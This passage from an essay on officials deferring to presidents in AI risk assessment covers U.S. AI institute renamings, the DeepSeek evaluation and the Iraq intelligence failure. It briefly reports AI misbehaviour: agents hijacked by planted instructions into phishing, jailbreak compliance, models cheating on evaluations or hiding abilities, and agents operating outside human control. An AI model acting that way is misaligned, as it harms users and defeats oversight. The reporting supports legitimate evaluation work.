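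Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) also listed a ban on licensing requirements as part of the new version. But that ban was already in the draft POLITICO published on May 22, as Cai (2026) reported in *Trump's unsigned AI executive order*. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works for BGR, concluded that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over delay but "lost the war".

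An earlier change had weakened the proposal much more but got less attention. In the first week of May, POLITICO reported on a system that could require companies to submit their models. Two weeks later the system was voluntary and its text included a ban on licensing. There is no report that Trump told the officials drafting it to make these changes. They may have guessed that he would never sign anything compulsory, which would make this the most important act of self-restraint in the episode. Or they may never have wanted compulsion, or their lawyers may have told them that the president couldn't impose it without Congress.

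The drafts from those two weeks would help settle this, especially if they have comments in the margin. A comment like "POTUS won't go for this" would show that officials were anticipating the president's objections, while one about statutory authority would suggest an ordinary legal problem.

### Other explanations

Lobbying best explains the timing of the cancellation, which came within hours of the calls. The 30-day limit also moved towards what industry had asked for. But two of the leading developers supported the order, and lobbying can't explain why someone removed CAISI's page two weeks earlier, unless a company objected to the page, and no report suggests that one did.

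Four people told Cai and colleagues that the delay was partly because several chief executives couldn't come at such short notice. This sounds plausible, but Trump later signed the order without any ceremony, so their attendance can't have mattered much.

Rivalry between offices is a plausible explanation for the page's removal. According to Kahn, the Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep leading the testing, the intelligence agencies wanted the job, and Bessent was running much of the response from the Treasury. Anyone hoping to move the work away from Commerce would have disliked a page showing that it had signed up most of the big developers. Sources told Axios that in June, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent's side thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

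Officials also disagreed loudly, and agencies were not too intimidated to reject a White House draft. The norm seems to have limited what officials said to the public far more than what they said to one another, which is roughly what its defenders would want.

It was also unclear who was in charge. Four current officials told POLITICO that Cairncross, who had little cybersecurity experience, was the wrong person to lead. His office had about three dozen people, compared with nearly 100 under Biden. A White House spokeswoman replied that he was doing excellent work, and his critics acknowledged that cuts elsewhere had put him in a difficult position. The Information blamed turnover, turf battles and clashing views for disrupting the administration's overall AI agenda.

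Weak coordination probably strengthened the norm. In a well-run White House, an official can ask somebody whether a statement is safe to make and get an answer that will still hold next week. Without such a person, she usually waits, because she can rarely be sure enough of the president's reaction to meet the threshold in the earlier decision rule.

### Private views in September

Trump's position was much clearer in September. The day after his remarks to reporters in Ireland, he posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was "a HOAX". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) quotes the posts. He also wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*. By September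 25 he had called for leaving AI "exactly where it is", as Gold (2026) put it in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*.

Meanwhile, Wiles, Bessent and other officials had been meeting almost daily since the June order to weigh risks and possible safeguards, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal. A July incident involving OpenAI's systems, hundreds of coordinated AI agents and the company Hugging Face reportedly made them more afraid of models operating outside human control. White House teams that included Vance studied how attackers might use AI against power grids and water systems, and the health department joined discussions of biological weapons. Raw Story published its summary of the Journal's account on September 17.

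The New York Times followed with its own account on September 18. As relayed in Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), the Times reported that AI failures over the summer had changed the minds of some officials who had once championed unregulated growth. They used to laugh off the possibility of cyberattacks, dangerous uses of biology, and interference with sensitive military systems, but now quietly admitted that these scenarios no longer seemed so far-fetched. No single official was coordinating AI policy, and several officials working on AI security had left in recent months.

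The Times and the Journal separately reported much the same thing, which is decent evidence that officials privately held a view they weren't expressing in public. But the sources were mostly or entirely anonymous, and people who talk to newspapers about a split often want one side to win.

The split was also narrower than the word "hoax" suggests. An official who worried about hacking in September disagreed with Trump's posts but not with the order he had signed in June. The order left out loss of human control, so an official who worried about that could not cite it in support.

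These officials were apparently open with Trump about their concerns. Wiles and Bessent had lobbied him for the order in person. Under the norm of neutral competence, career staff give the president frank advice and keep quiet in public, which is a reasonable standard for appointees too. But officials' silence leaves the public less informed. In polling that Hashim and colleagues cite, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". The public had heard the president's assessment of that risk, but had to learn about his staff's worries about AI from unnamed sources.

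Insiders told the Times that Trump's combative stance was really about the markets, because he feared that a pause in AI's growth could bring down the wider economy. If so, "hoax" was at least partly a message to investors, and an official who adjusted a risk estimate to match it would be deferring to a view the president might not hold.

### What happened to those who spoke first

Hassett received a public rebuke within hours, but two weeks later Kahn still described him as director of the National Economic Council. Lutnick had also recovered from going off message. These penalties were mild compared with the dismissals in other agencies. They would matter mainly to people who value access to the president above everything else, as many in the White House do.

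The reports don't give reasons for most of the departures from the AI security staff, and people often leave demanding jobs, so it's unclear whether the departures were a more serious consequence of waiting for the president.

Outside the government, Anthropic's Dario Amodei seems to have suffered more for proposing a slowdown first than others did for supporting it afterward. According to Raw Story's summary of the Times, he fell out of favor after the proposal, while Sam Altman and Musk, who supported parts of the idea, stayed in regular contact with Trump. But Anthropic had been fighting the administration for months, so the proposal may not fully explain the difference.

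Speaking first doesn't seem to have moved policy the way the speaker wanted. Hassett's remark alarmed the industry and led the White House to publicly promise restraint, and the order that followed was far weaker than drug approval. Bessent, who had worried that AI-enabled attacks could destabilize the banks, worked mostly in private. Wiles was receptive, and together they got most of their draft signed. Sacks also worked in private, and he got a delay and a shorter review period with one phone call.

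An official who wants AI safeguards could therefore keep quiet in public because she has noticed that discretion works better, not because she is afraid. Outsiders can't tell which reason explains her silence. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters held no office and had no such reason to keep quiet. In the week of the cancelled signing, they published a letter urging Trump to test and approve powerful models before release.

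### Britain's missing bill

Foreign governments can also defer to a US president. Britain's Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the developers of the most powerful AI models. In February 2025 the Guardian, citing three unnamed Labour figures, reported that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration. They had meant to publish it before Christmas. The bill would have required companies to hand over their large models for testing by the government's AI Security Institute, which relied on voluntary access.

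The sources described no request from Washington. If they were right, British ministers were guessing how Trump would react, only weeks after he took office. The argument that officials should defer to an elected president doesn't apply here, because British voters didn't elect him. But ministers have to consider trade and investment, and they answer to Parliament for a delay, so their decision was closer to an ordinary foreign-policy judgment than to a civil servant hiding a report.

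In June 2025 the Guardian reported a further delay of at least a year, this time because ministers wanted a broader bill that would also deal with copyright. They had still not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

The following May, when the Trump administration began to discuss reviewing models before release, officials and people in the industry told the New York Times that the American process might resemble one Britain was developing.

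## Changing the names and the subjects of the work

An official who doesn't want to drop a project can sometimes rename it. *Relabelling* means changing the name or vocabulary of work while some or all of its substance continues. Suppose the team in the water company case called its test an "AI safety evaluation" in 2024 and an "AI security assessment" in 2025. The team only relabelled the work if the model, the simulated control system and the scoring stayed the same. If it instead dropped the test and measured whether a Chinese model repeats its government's slogans, it changed the subject of the work, regardless of the title.

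Relabelling can be direction or self-restraint, depending on whether anyone ordered the change. If the experiments carry on, the self-restraint is mild.

The Pentagon changed little more than the name when it renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026. The office got a logo and a new web address, and existing programs were to continue "uninterrupted under the new banner", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

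### How "safety" left the center's name

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the AI Safety Institute in London on November 1, 2023, days after Britain had announced an institute of the same name. The Commerce Department released the institute's strategy in May 2024 and said NIST had set up the institute "at the direction of President Biden". The strategy covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024).

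On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) used nearly the same wording as before, "Under the direction of President Trump". Such phrases are routine in press statements and don't show that either president chose a name.

Five days earlier, the plan had been to call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to two sources cited in Axios's *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). One of them had seen a draft press release that gave the center largely the same responsibilities as before. So someone removed "safety" from the name within those five days. Trump or Lutnick may have objected to the word, or an aide may have guessed that they would. The two accounts of the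 name are equally consistent with each of these possibilities.

Lutnick presented the change as a break with the past. He said that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute's standards were voluntary, however, and FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded that its primary role was "more or less the same".

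The center's new task list, published by MeriTalk, supports both Lutnick's account and FedScoop's. CAISI would still write guidelines, sign voluntary agreements with developers, test models for dangerous capabilities and coordinate with other agencies. But public safety and individual rights were missing from the list, and the center now had to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The old institute had instead organized an international network of AI safety institutes. That network has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, without the word "safety."

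The center kept its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, later renegotiated them, and added others. NIST lists a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit, and one to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI that the government buys. By April 2026 the center's technical teams included ones for cyber, for chemical and biological work, and for agent security, according to Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*. A wiki is weak evidence, but those teams match the task list.

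### From AI to SI

The next name was clearly Trump's own preference. At the launch of his AI Action Plan in July 2025, he said of the term artificial intelligence, "I don't even like the name." He suggested "supreme intelligence" that December and settled on "super intelligence" at the United Nations on September 22, 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). A week later he ordered the executive branch to use it.

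Under the order, super intelligence (SI) means whatever federal law already defines as AI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump exempted existing rules, contracts and grants, and gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress.

By October 12 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Replacing "AI" with "SI" in the old name would have produced the Center for SI Standards and Innovation. The new name instead has an abbreviation that sounds almost exactly like the old one.

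NIST repeats the 2025 list of tasks nearly word for word on its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, with "SI" in place of "AI". Its other changes were mainly to replace mentions of its Information Technology Laboratory with "NIST staff". It kept "Department of Defense", although the administration had already renamed that department.

The center's management changed much more than its task list, in ways that someone following only the names would have missed. Reuters, relaying a report by The Information, wrote in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier. Three of its senior officials were now to move to the White House and report to the two men. If the report is right, Cairncross already had some authority over the center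 when he helped stop its public reports in June, and the instruction to stop them was less irregular than it looked.

Agencies adopted the new vocabulary quickly. NIST edited its general AI page, now called *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after Trump signed the order. At NASA, top officials pressed staff to speed up the changes, according to internal documents and recordings described in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026). *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the department extended the term to emails, speeches and official titles.

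Trump called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". On November 13, when every flight in the country was grounded, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether AI might be to blame. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," Mullin said, though Hendrix thought he almost seemed to be joking. But half of the 12 research projects in one Energy Department announcement still have "AI" in their names, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

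These changes mostly direct the work and reveal little about its findings. An official can write "SI" and still report that a model is dangerous. But the new vocabulary can make risk assessments confusing, because "superintelligence" already meant a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and an assessor who wants to warn about that now needs another word for it. The center is now taking comments on a draft called *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. In this field, "uplift" usually means how much an AI model improves what a person can do, such as making a weapon, but a reader could easily think the draft is about machines that outthink humanity.

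### The words NIST removed

The changes of March 2025 got less attention than the new names but affected the work more. A consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits helped NIST's AI Safety Institute with its research. WIRED reported that month that NIST had sent the members a revised cooperation agreement, which no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills expected of them. In the new version, NIST asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

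NIST also removed two kinds of work that the earlier agreement had encouraged: work on models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth, and work on tools to trace and label AI-generated content.

The additions came almost straight from Trump's executive order of January 2025, which mentions ideological bias, human flourishing and economic competitiveness. But the order doesn't use the word "safety", and somebody between the White House and NIST decided to delete "AI safety". There may have been an instruction that never became public, but if there was a firm rule against the word, it is hard to see why Commerce was still planning a Center for AI *Safety* and Leadership at the end of May. Officials seem to have been guessing what the president wanted and reaching different conclusions.

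NIST later took "Safety Institute" out of the consortium's name as well. In 2024 the consortium had five working groups, including one on synthetic content. It now has six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI, and NIST describes the consortium's focus as "AI innovation and adoption". Members can still study fairness on their own, but no longer with a federal partner.

In July 2025 the AI Action Plan instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is a voluntary guide, published in January 2023, that companies use to find and manage the risks of their AI systems.

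Deleting the references to misinformation matters more than deleting those to diversity. The framework's passage on diversity concerns who takes part in managing AI risk, and a company could drop it without changing any of its tests. But models can produce misinformation, and a company that follows a guide without the word has less reason to measure how often its model invents false news stories.

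Other old terms remain in use. NIST's super intelligence page still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework" and to a planned supplement on "trustworthy AI" in critical infrastructure. Congress used the word "trustworthy" in the law that requires the framework, which may help explain why the word survived.

### "Demonstrable risks"

Since June 2025, the center's task list has said that its tests of dangerous capabilities will focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

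There are good reasons for this. A small center can't study everything, and, as in Morris's model, a tester who can demonstrate a danger doesn't need a skeptical president to trust her.

The phrase can also cover risks it doesn't name. "Such as" introduces examples, and researchers can demonstrate in an experiment that a model cheats or deceives its overseers. The center itself has published a blog post called *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. But a nervous official may treat the examples as the complete list, especially when two of the three are weapons and the third is hacking.

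A more serious problem is that the center has a lower standard for raising concerns about Chinese models, where a possibility is enough. Commerce asked it to assess potential vulnerabilities in "adversaries' AI systems" and "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". The list contains no matching task for covert behavior in American models, although they could also hide their abilities from testers. The department did say that the center would look for threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", so nothing forbids such a study, but a cautious tester would propose other work first.

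The focus on demonstrable risks can also delay assessment. Some dangers are easy to demonstrate only once a model can do the damage, but assessment is supposed to happen before then.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

In September 2025, CAISI carried out its first big public evaluation, of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared three of them (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks covering ability, cost, security and censorship.

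The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI built agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as handling email, and planted malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents running on the updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on American frontier models. Some sent phishing emails or ran malware in the simulation. The testers also made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. The updated R1 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American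 models.

A ratio like "12 times" can mislead because it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. But there is little reason to think the testers slanted the security results. Earlier in 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on R1, and it blocked none of them.

The choice of subject is harder to judge. The evidence alone could justify it, because downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025 and American businesses were starting to use them. The center had also been told to cover adversary systems and "the state of international AI competition", which explains why a body that assesses risk was comparing prices. Given those instructions, the testers did not need to guess what the president wanted.

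Convenience might also explain why CAISI chose to evaluate DeepSeek. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI could test them without the company's permission, whereas American developers provide access to theirs voluntarily. But OpenAI had also released gpt-oss for anyone to download, and CAISI tested it only for comparison with DeepSeek.

The mandate explains well why the center studied Chinese models, but not why it published no comparable study of an American one, since the task list asks for evaluations of "U.S. and adversary" systems in the same sentence. One reasonable explanation is that the center chose a safe subject. Its small staff and its wish to stay on good terms with the companies may also have contributed.

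### Britain's institute becomes the AI Security Institute

Britain renamed its institute before the United States did. On February 14, 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech, and set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office.

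The timing gives some reason to suspect that the change was meant to please the Trump administration. Vice President JD Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris three days earlier, and ministers were reportedly holding back their AI bill to stay close to Trump. But a government usually needs more than three days to plan a new team with another department. Kyle also said that the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

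The institute's later work largely supports them. In July 2025 it launched a fund of more than £15 million for research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. This research fits the old meaning of "AI safety" very closely. In Britain, at least, work on advanced AI seems to have suffered little from the change of word, though anyone who had hoped the institute would study bias did lose out.

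### What Biden wanted studied

The same questions apply to President Biden, who favoured the word "safety". In the Commerce Department's May 2024 announcement, Secretary Gina Raimondo said she wanted societies that "uphold human rights, safety, and trust" to write the rules for AI. Biden's executive order told officials to work on discrimination, labelling AI-generated content and biological weapons. In response, NIST produced guidance on synthetic content and a list of generative AI risks that included environmental harm. These subjects were prominent partly because the president wanted them, just as Chinese models were in 2025.

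In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, which they said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI development. That was a disagreement about values, and an election is a proper way to settle it.

Other critics questioned the science. In December 2023 leaders of both parties on the House science committee wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside groups through the new institute. They complained that findings in AI safety research were often self-referential and hadn't been through enough criticism by outside experts. A few months later VentureBeat reported, from anonymous sources, that some NIST staff objected to the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his worries about AI catastrophe, who did get the job. The staff feared that his ties to effective altruism, a movement that gives such risks high priority, would damage the institute's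 objectivity. Their complaint was about what this report calls selection, and later complaints about Trump's appointees took the same form.

Officials in 2024 also had an incentive to relabel work in the other direction. Calling an ordinary reliability test "AI safety" would have made it sound closer to the president's priorities, and some officials probably did this.

But the institute tested for a narrower set of risks than its language suggested. With its British counterpart, it published evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. They covered biology, cyber operations, and software and AI development, and neither tested for discrimination. Before Trump's officials renamed the institute for its supposed excesses, its public testing already focused mostly on the dangers they would later call demonstrable.

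Both of those evaluations were of new American models, however, and not of Chinese ones like those the center wrote about under Trump.

### Did new words protect the old work?

Relabelling may have saved the center. Axios reported that it had narrowly escaped deep staff cuts early in 2025, and a body with "safety" in its name was an easy target after Vance's speech. The center's new name referred to standards and innovation, but it kept most of its tasks and its access to the leading developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wanted the center to survive, welcomed its continuing focus on model evaluation and security risks. The group also tactfully invited Trump to take credit for NIST's AI evaluation work by pointing out that it dated back to his first term.

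The other reading is that the new wording changed what officials looked for. The day after Lutnick's announcement, the public policy scholar Carvao (2025) wrote that the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation". A month later, Carvao called the new name "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and competition.

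The first reading is right about hacking and biological and chemical weapons. Officials tested for those risks under Biden and kept testing for them under two new names. The second reading is right about discrimination, synthetic content and, for the public at least, American models. The new names probably caused little of this. NIST dropped discrimination and synthetic content from its consortium agreement three months before it renamed the institute. Commerce gave the center its focus on foreign rivals through a task list, which would have had the same effect whatever the center was called.

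Research on deception and loss of control falls in between. A tester can put a study of cheating models under "agent security", and she may be wise to. But relabelling only works if the approved list has a heading close enough to the old subject, and a colleague who studied discrimination in 2024 had no such heading to move to. If the tester leaves, her successor will inherit a project whose title doesn't show that it was about whether people can keep control of AI systems.

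## Do officials change their judgments or only keep quiet?

A tester can rename her project without changing her findings, or she can slant the findings to suit whoever will read them. Slanting findings can do more harm than withholding them, because the reader doesn't know that anything is wrong.

Suppose the water company will pay for better defences only if it thinks an attack on its control system would probably succeed. The head of the testing team puts the chance at 60%. If she withholds her report, the company has no government finding and may hire its own testers. If she writes 30%, the company leaves its defences as they are and hires nobody. It can't correct the figure because it doesn't know she lowered it.

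Selective withholding can mislead as badly as changing the judgments themselves. If a center finds five models dangerous and five safe, it can publish only the five reassuring reports without altering any of its findings. But anyone who takes those reports as typical will think the models are much safer than the center found them to be.

No official is publicly known to have slanted a federal AI assessment. The critics in the Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November 2026 were worried about what might happen to CAISSI's findings. Transformer reported that the administration had already removed a director of the center, taken down a web page and stopped reports that year. Those actions affected who did the work and what the public saw, but none is known to have changed a result. NIST did not publish any version of its report on the Arlington exercise.

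This is only mildly reassuring, because an outsider usually needs both the draft and the final text to detect whether officials shaded a judgment, and nobody has leaked such a pair from CAISI. Intelligence and science agencies have left much fuller records.

### Iraq's weapons

On October 1, 2002, the US intelligence agencies gave Congress their joint judgment on Iraq's weapons, in a document called a National Intelligence Estimate. They concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear program. Both judgments were wrong. President George W. Bush's administration was making the case for war at the time, so every analyst knew which answer it would welcome.

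Two official inquiries later asked whether politics had produced the error. Staff interviewed more than 200 people for the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). The chairman, Pat Roberts, appealed at least nine times for officials to come forward if anyone had pressed them to alter an assessment. No analyst said this had happened on Iraq's weapons. Critics were suspicious of Vice President Dick Cheney's visits to the CIA, about five to eight in a year and a half, but analysts who had briefed him said he asked probing questions and listened to the answers.

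A presidential commission led by Judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb reached the same conclusion in March 2005. When its staff questioned the analysts in detail, the analysts said they had believed their judgments at the time. Many couldn't see how they could have reached a different judgment from the evidence.

I find this fairly strong evidence that nobody ordered the analysts to change their conclusions, because they had made one of the worst mistakes in the history of their profession and political pressure would have been a handy excuse. But most still had careers in intelligence, where admitting that you changed a judgment under pressure is probably worse than admitting an honest error.

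### Bending without an order

Paul Pillar, the senior intelligence analyst for the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, thought the inquiries had asked the wrong question. In *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, Pillar (2006) wrote that analysts knew war was coming and which conclusions the administration would disapprove of, and that they "felt a strong wind consistently blowing in one direction". He added that the wish to bend with it is natural, "even if unconscious".

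He was more specific in a public Council on Foreign Relations interview, *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*. He said both inquiries had essentially asked analysts whether anyone had directly pressured them, and the analysts had unsurprisingly said no. He described three subtler ways pressure can work. Policymakers' questions lead analysts to spend more of their time on one side of a case. Dozens of analysts each choose slightly different words than they otherwise would. And managers approve a draft more readily if it suits the policy, because they want to avoid giving policymakers an unwelcome paper.

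The Washington Examiner's *(Update) “Politicized” Intelligence and the CIA* (2006) quotes a good reply from Roberts, that the committee had interviewed Pillar too and he had not mentioned such pressure then. The Christian Science Monitor's *Politicizing intelligence?* objected that Pillar's own evidence pointed to pressure from inside the intelligence agencies, not from the White House.

The Monitor's objection is correct about where the pressure came from, but it does little to rule out the president's influence. A manager inside the agency who holds back a draft because she fears the White House's reaction is still restraining herself because of what she expects the president to think. It is harder to show that this was her reason. The commission did find that some managers rewarded analysts who agreed with the consensus on Iraq's weapons and discouraged those who didn't. But in an employee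 survey in April 2004, 17% of analysts at the CIA's weapons center said that managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones, compared with 23% across the CIA's analytic directorate. So the managers' behavior may have been a common problem at the CIA rather than a response to the president.

The inquiries' own interviews offer some support for Pillar. A senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senate staff that people generally understood which assessments the Pentagon's civilian leaders would be receptive to. When asked, he couldn't give an example of this affecting work on Iraq, but he did have one about Israel. After he said in a briefing that Israeli forces "assassinated" terrorist leaders, a senior official told him not to use such a sensitive word. The analyst came back with articles from the Hebrew press in which he had highlighted the word, but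 he never used it in a briefing again.

An Energy Department analyst went further, telling the commission that his department "did not want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq wasn't rebuilding its nuclear program. He also said that nobody had pressed the department to agree that it was. His account comes close to describing self-restraint, although the department apparently did believe the assessment it signed.

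### Repeated questions

In FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark?* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner distinguishes direct politicization, in which policymakers bully analysts, from indirect politicization, in which they signal what they want and what will happen to people who don't provide it. He argues that in 2002 officials sent this signal by returning to the same issues until some analysts suspected they were looking for a different answer.

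The CIA's head of analysis accepted that an analyst might see repeated questions that way. But she told Senate staff that the examples concerned terrorism, not weapons, and that policymakers often ask again because a new report has come in. The commission thought policymakers were entitled to press analysts on their evidence even when they disliked the conclusions.

Hard questions improve an estimate only if they are also asked about welcome answers. If analysts get ten follow-up questions when they report that Iraq has no weapons and none when they report that it does, they will find more evidence for weapons even if everyone involved is honest.

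Rovner's best evidence is the timing. Until the middle of 2002, he writes, policymakers tolerated disagreement among the agencies, and analysts were candid about how little they knew. From that summer the estimates became more ominous, although there was little new information. No earlier estimate had put Iraq's chemical stockpile above 100 tons, but in the October estimate analysts gave a range of 100 to 500 tons, taking the upper figure from the size of the stockpile before the 1991 Gulf War. They also stated definitively for the first time that Iraq had biological weapons.

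The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says that a change on that schedule "suggests, but does not prove" that policymakers' views had begun to influence the agencies unduly. Some of the change has innocent explanations. After September 11, 2001, missing a threat looked much worse than exaggerating one. The agencies also wrote the estimate in about three weeks, when such work normally takes months. A CIA analyst said it was "pieces pulled together" from earlier papers, and several others wished they had had time to put the caveats back.

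### The missing caveats

The clearest change is between the classified estimate and the unclassified white paper that the CIA published on the same subject three days later. In the estimate, the agencies wrote, "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating" biological agents. The CIA dropped "We judge that" from the public version, presenting a judgment as fact. It also cut an admission that the agencies had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile.

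Other edits changed substance as well as tone. One removed a dissent by the Air Force's intelligence staff, who had the main responsibility for analyzing drones and doubted that Iraq was building them chiefly to spread chemical or biological agents. Another gave a key judgment a new phrase about using biological weapons against the American homeland. The Senate committee concluded that cutting the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public.

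This looks like shading, but the motive isn't certain. Officials on the National Intelligence Council, which drafted the estimate, said they left disagreements out of public papers to avoid giving a foreign government a cover story. If Iraq learned that some American experts thought its aluminum tubes were for rockets, it could tell inspectors the same. That concern could justify hiding the dissent about the tubes, and perhaps gaps in what the agencies knew, but it doesn't justify deleting "we judge", since an enemy would learn nothing from those words.

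The commission blamed confusion in the drafting. The White House had asked for a public paper in May 2002, months before anyone began the classified estimate, and the drafters worked on the two separately before trying to make them match. Prados notes in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that a July draft of the white paper survives, so work on the public "summary" started before the estimate it was supposed to summarize. This timing makes the commission's explanation more believable, and it also shows that the White House wanted a public document before the agencies had jointly reached a view.

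In Britain, one official put the motive in writing, though he was a publicist and not an assessor. While the prime minister's staff were preparing their own dossier on Iraq, Daniel Pruce of the communications office wrote: "The more we advertise that unsupported assertions…come from intelligence, the better."

### Did the analysts believe it?

The analysts who judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction mostly believed it. Pillar didn't think the estimates would have been fundamentally different without politicization, though he thought their wording, emphasis and caveats would have changed. The Clinton administration and most Western intelligence services had also believed that Iraq had these weapons, so Bush's wishes can't have been the source of the belief.

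The administration wanted a finding that Iraq and al-Qaeda were allied at least as much as it wanted one on Iraqi weapons, and some analysts knew it. But according to Pillar, the agencies never judged the relationship to be anything close to an alliance, and officials who wanted to claim one had to pick out raw reports themselves. In the same months, the agencies gave the same leaders stronger language on weapons. The most likely reason for the difference is that analysts already leaned toward the administration's preferred conclusion on weapons.

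Pressure may have done the most damage after October 2002, by making it harder for anyone to reconsider the estimates. UN inspectors returned to Iraq that winter and reported no sign of a revived weapons program. Rovner found that their reports had no apparent effect on American or British estimates, partly because the agencies had published their conclusions and would have had to admit error in public. A CIA officer was told "it's not about intelligence anymore" when he tried to arrange a meeting about a source inside the Iraqi government who contradicted the estimate.

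The commission itself reported that two analysts suffered for asking the agency to reconsider. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) called this the most damning evidence against the commission's finding of no politicization. One of the analysts had worked out that an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, the main source for the claim about mobile biological weapons laboratories, was a fabricator. His office director accused him of "making waves", and he had to leave the weapons center. This happened in late 2003, after the invasion, so it can't explain what analysts wrote in 2002, but it does show what analysts who raised doubts later could expect.

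### Venezuela

In 2025, US intelligence analysts stood by a judgment despite a written instruction to revise it. That March, Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law, to deport alleged members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. His legal case depended partly on the claim that President Nicolás Maduro's government was directing the gang. US intelligence agencies had already concluded that it probably wasn't.

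Joe Kent, then acting chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, asked the National Intelligence Council to rethink the matter. According to emails that the New York Times reported in May, he later asked for some rewriting so that nobody could use the document against Gabbard or the president. The council finished its memo on April 7 and kept the main conclusion. After the memo became public in May, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chairman, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, the Associated Press reported. Gabbard's office accused the two of politicizing intelligence themselves.

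Asking for another look was defensible in itself, since the FBI partly disagreed with the other agencies. Its analysts thought that some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members to travel. But wanting to protect the president from a document, though a reason to change its wording, is not evidence that its conclusion is false.

The case is evidence against the simple theory that pressure changes findings. These analysts had received a clear request, knew which answer was preferred and could lose their jobs, but they still reported what they thought. Their successors have the same evidence to assess, but they know much more about the penalty for an unwelcome finding.

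### What climate scientists reported

In 2006 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that had criticized Bush's science policy, sent a questionnaire to more than 1,600 climate scientists at seven federal agencies. About one in six (279) replied. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 46% said they had seen or experienced pressure to remove "climate change", "global warming" or similar terms from their work, and 43% said they had seen or experienced edits during review that changed the meaning of a finding.

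These percentages may be too high, because scientists with a grievance had more reason to respond. If none of the nonrespondents had anything to report, the 46% would fall to about 8% of everyone surveyed. Some respondents may also have described the same incident, since the question covered what they saw happen to others. But the percentages may instead be too low, because the most frightened scientists may not have replied. Even 8% would be roughly 130 people, too many to attribute to a few quarrels with editors.

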